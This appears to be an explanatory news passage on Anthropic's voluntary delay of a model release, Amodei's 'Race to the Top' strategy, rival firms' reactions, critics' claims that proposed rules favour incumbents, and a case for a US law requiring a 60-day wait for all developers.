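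Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals, so its restraint doesn't depend entirely on what they do. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Freedom Bunker. The company also had new investors to satisfy, having raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on 19 November. But Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic remains free to speed up again.

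The response from other companies was mixed. Within hours of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Amodei hopes that responsible companies will set an example that influences the others by attracting talented staff and customers. This strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", involves no threat.

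A company could in principle try to deter its rivals by promising to stay slow only as long as they did. The promise would have little effect at present, because competitors already expect each other to move as fast as they can. It might work better among a few companies that all wanted to slow down and could check on one another.

Critics suspect that the proposed rules would also serve the leading firms' commercial interests. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Freedom Bunker's readers, in effect, that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and then keep others out. Some disarmament activists objected to virtual arsenals on similar grounds.

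Unlike rival states, companies in the same country share a government that can make them all obey the same law. Amodei wants the United States to use that power, since a single company that ignored voluntary limits could endanger everyone. A law could require every American developer to wait 60 days, so none would have to trust its domestic competitors to wait voluntarily. The law would not bind a Chinese company, so the problem of trust between companies would become one between governments.
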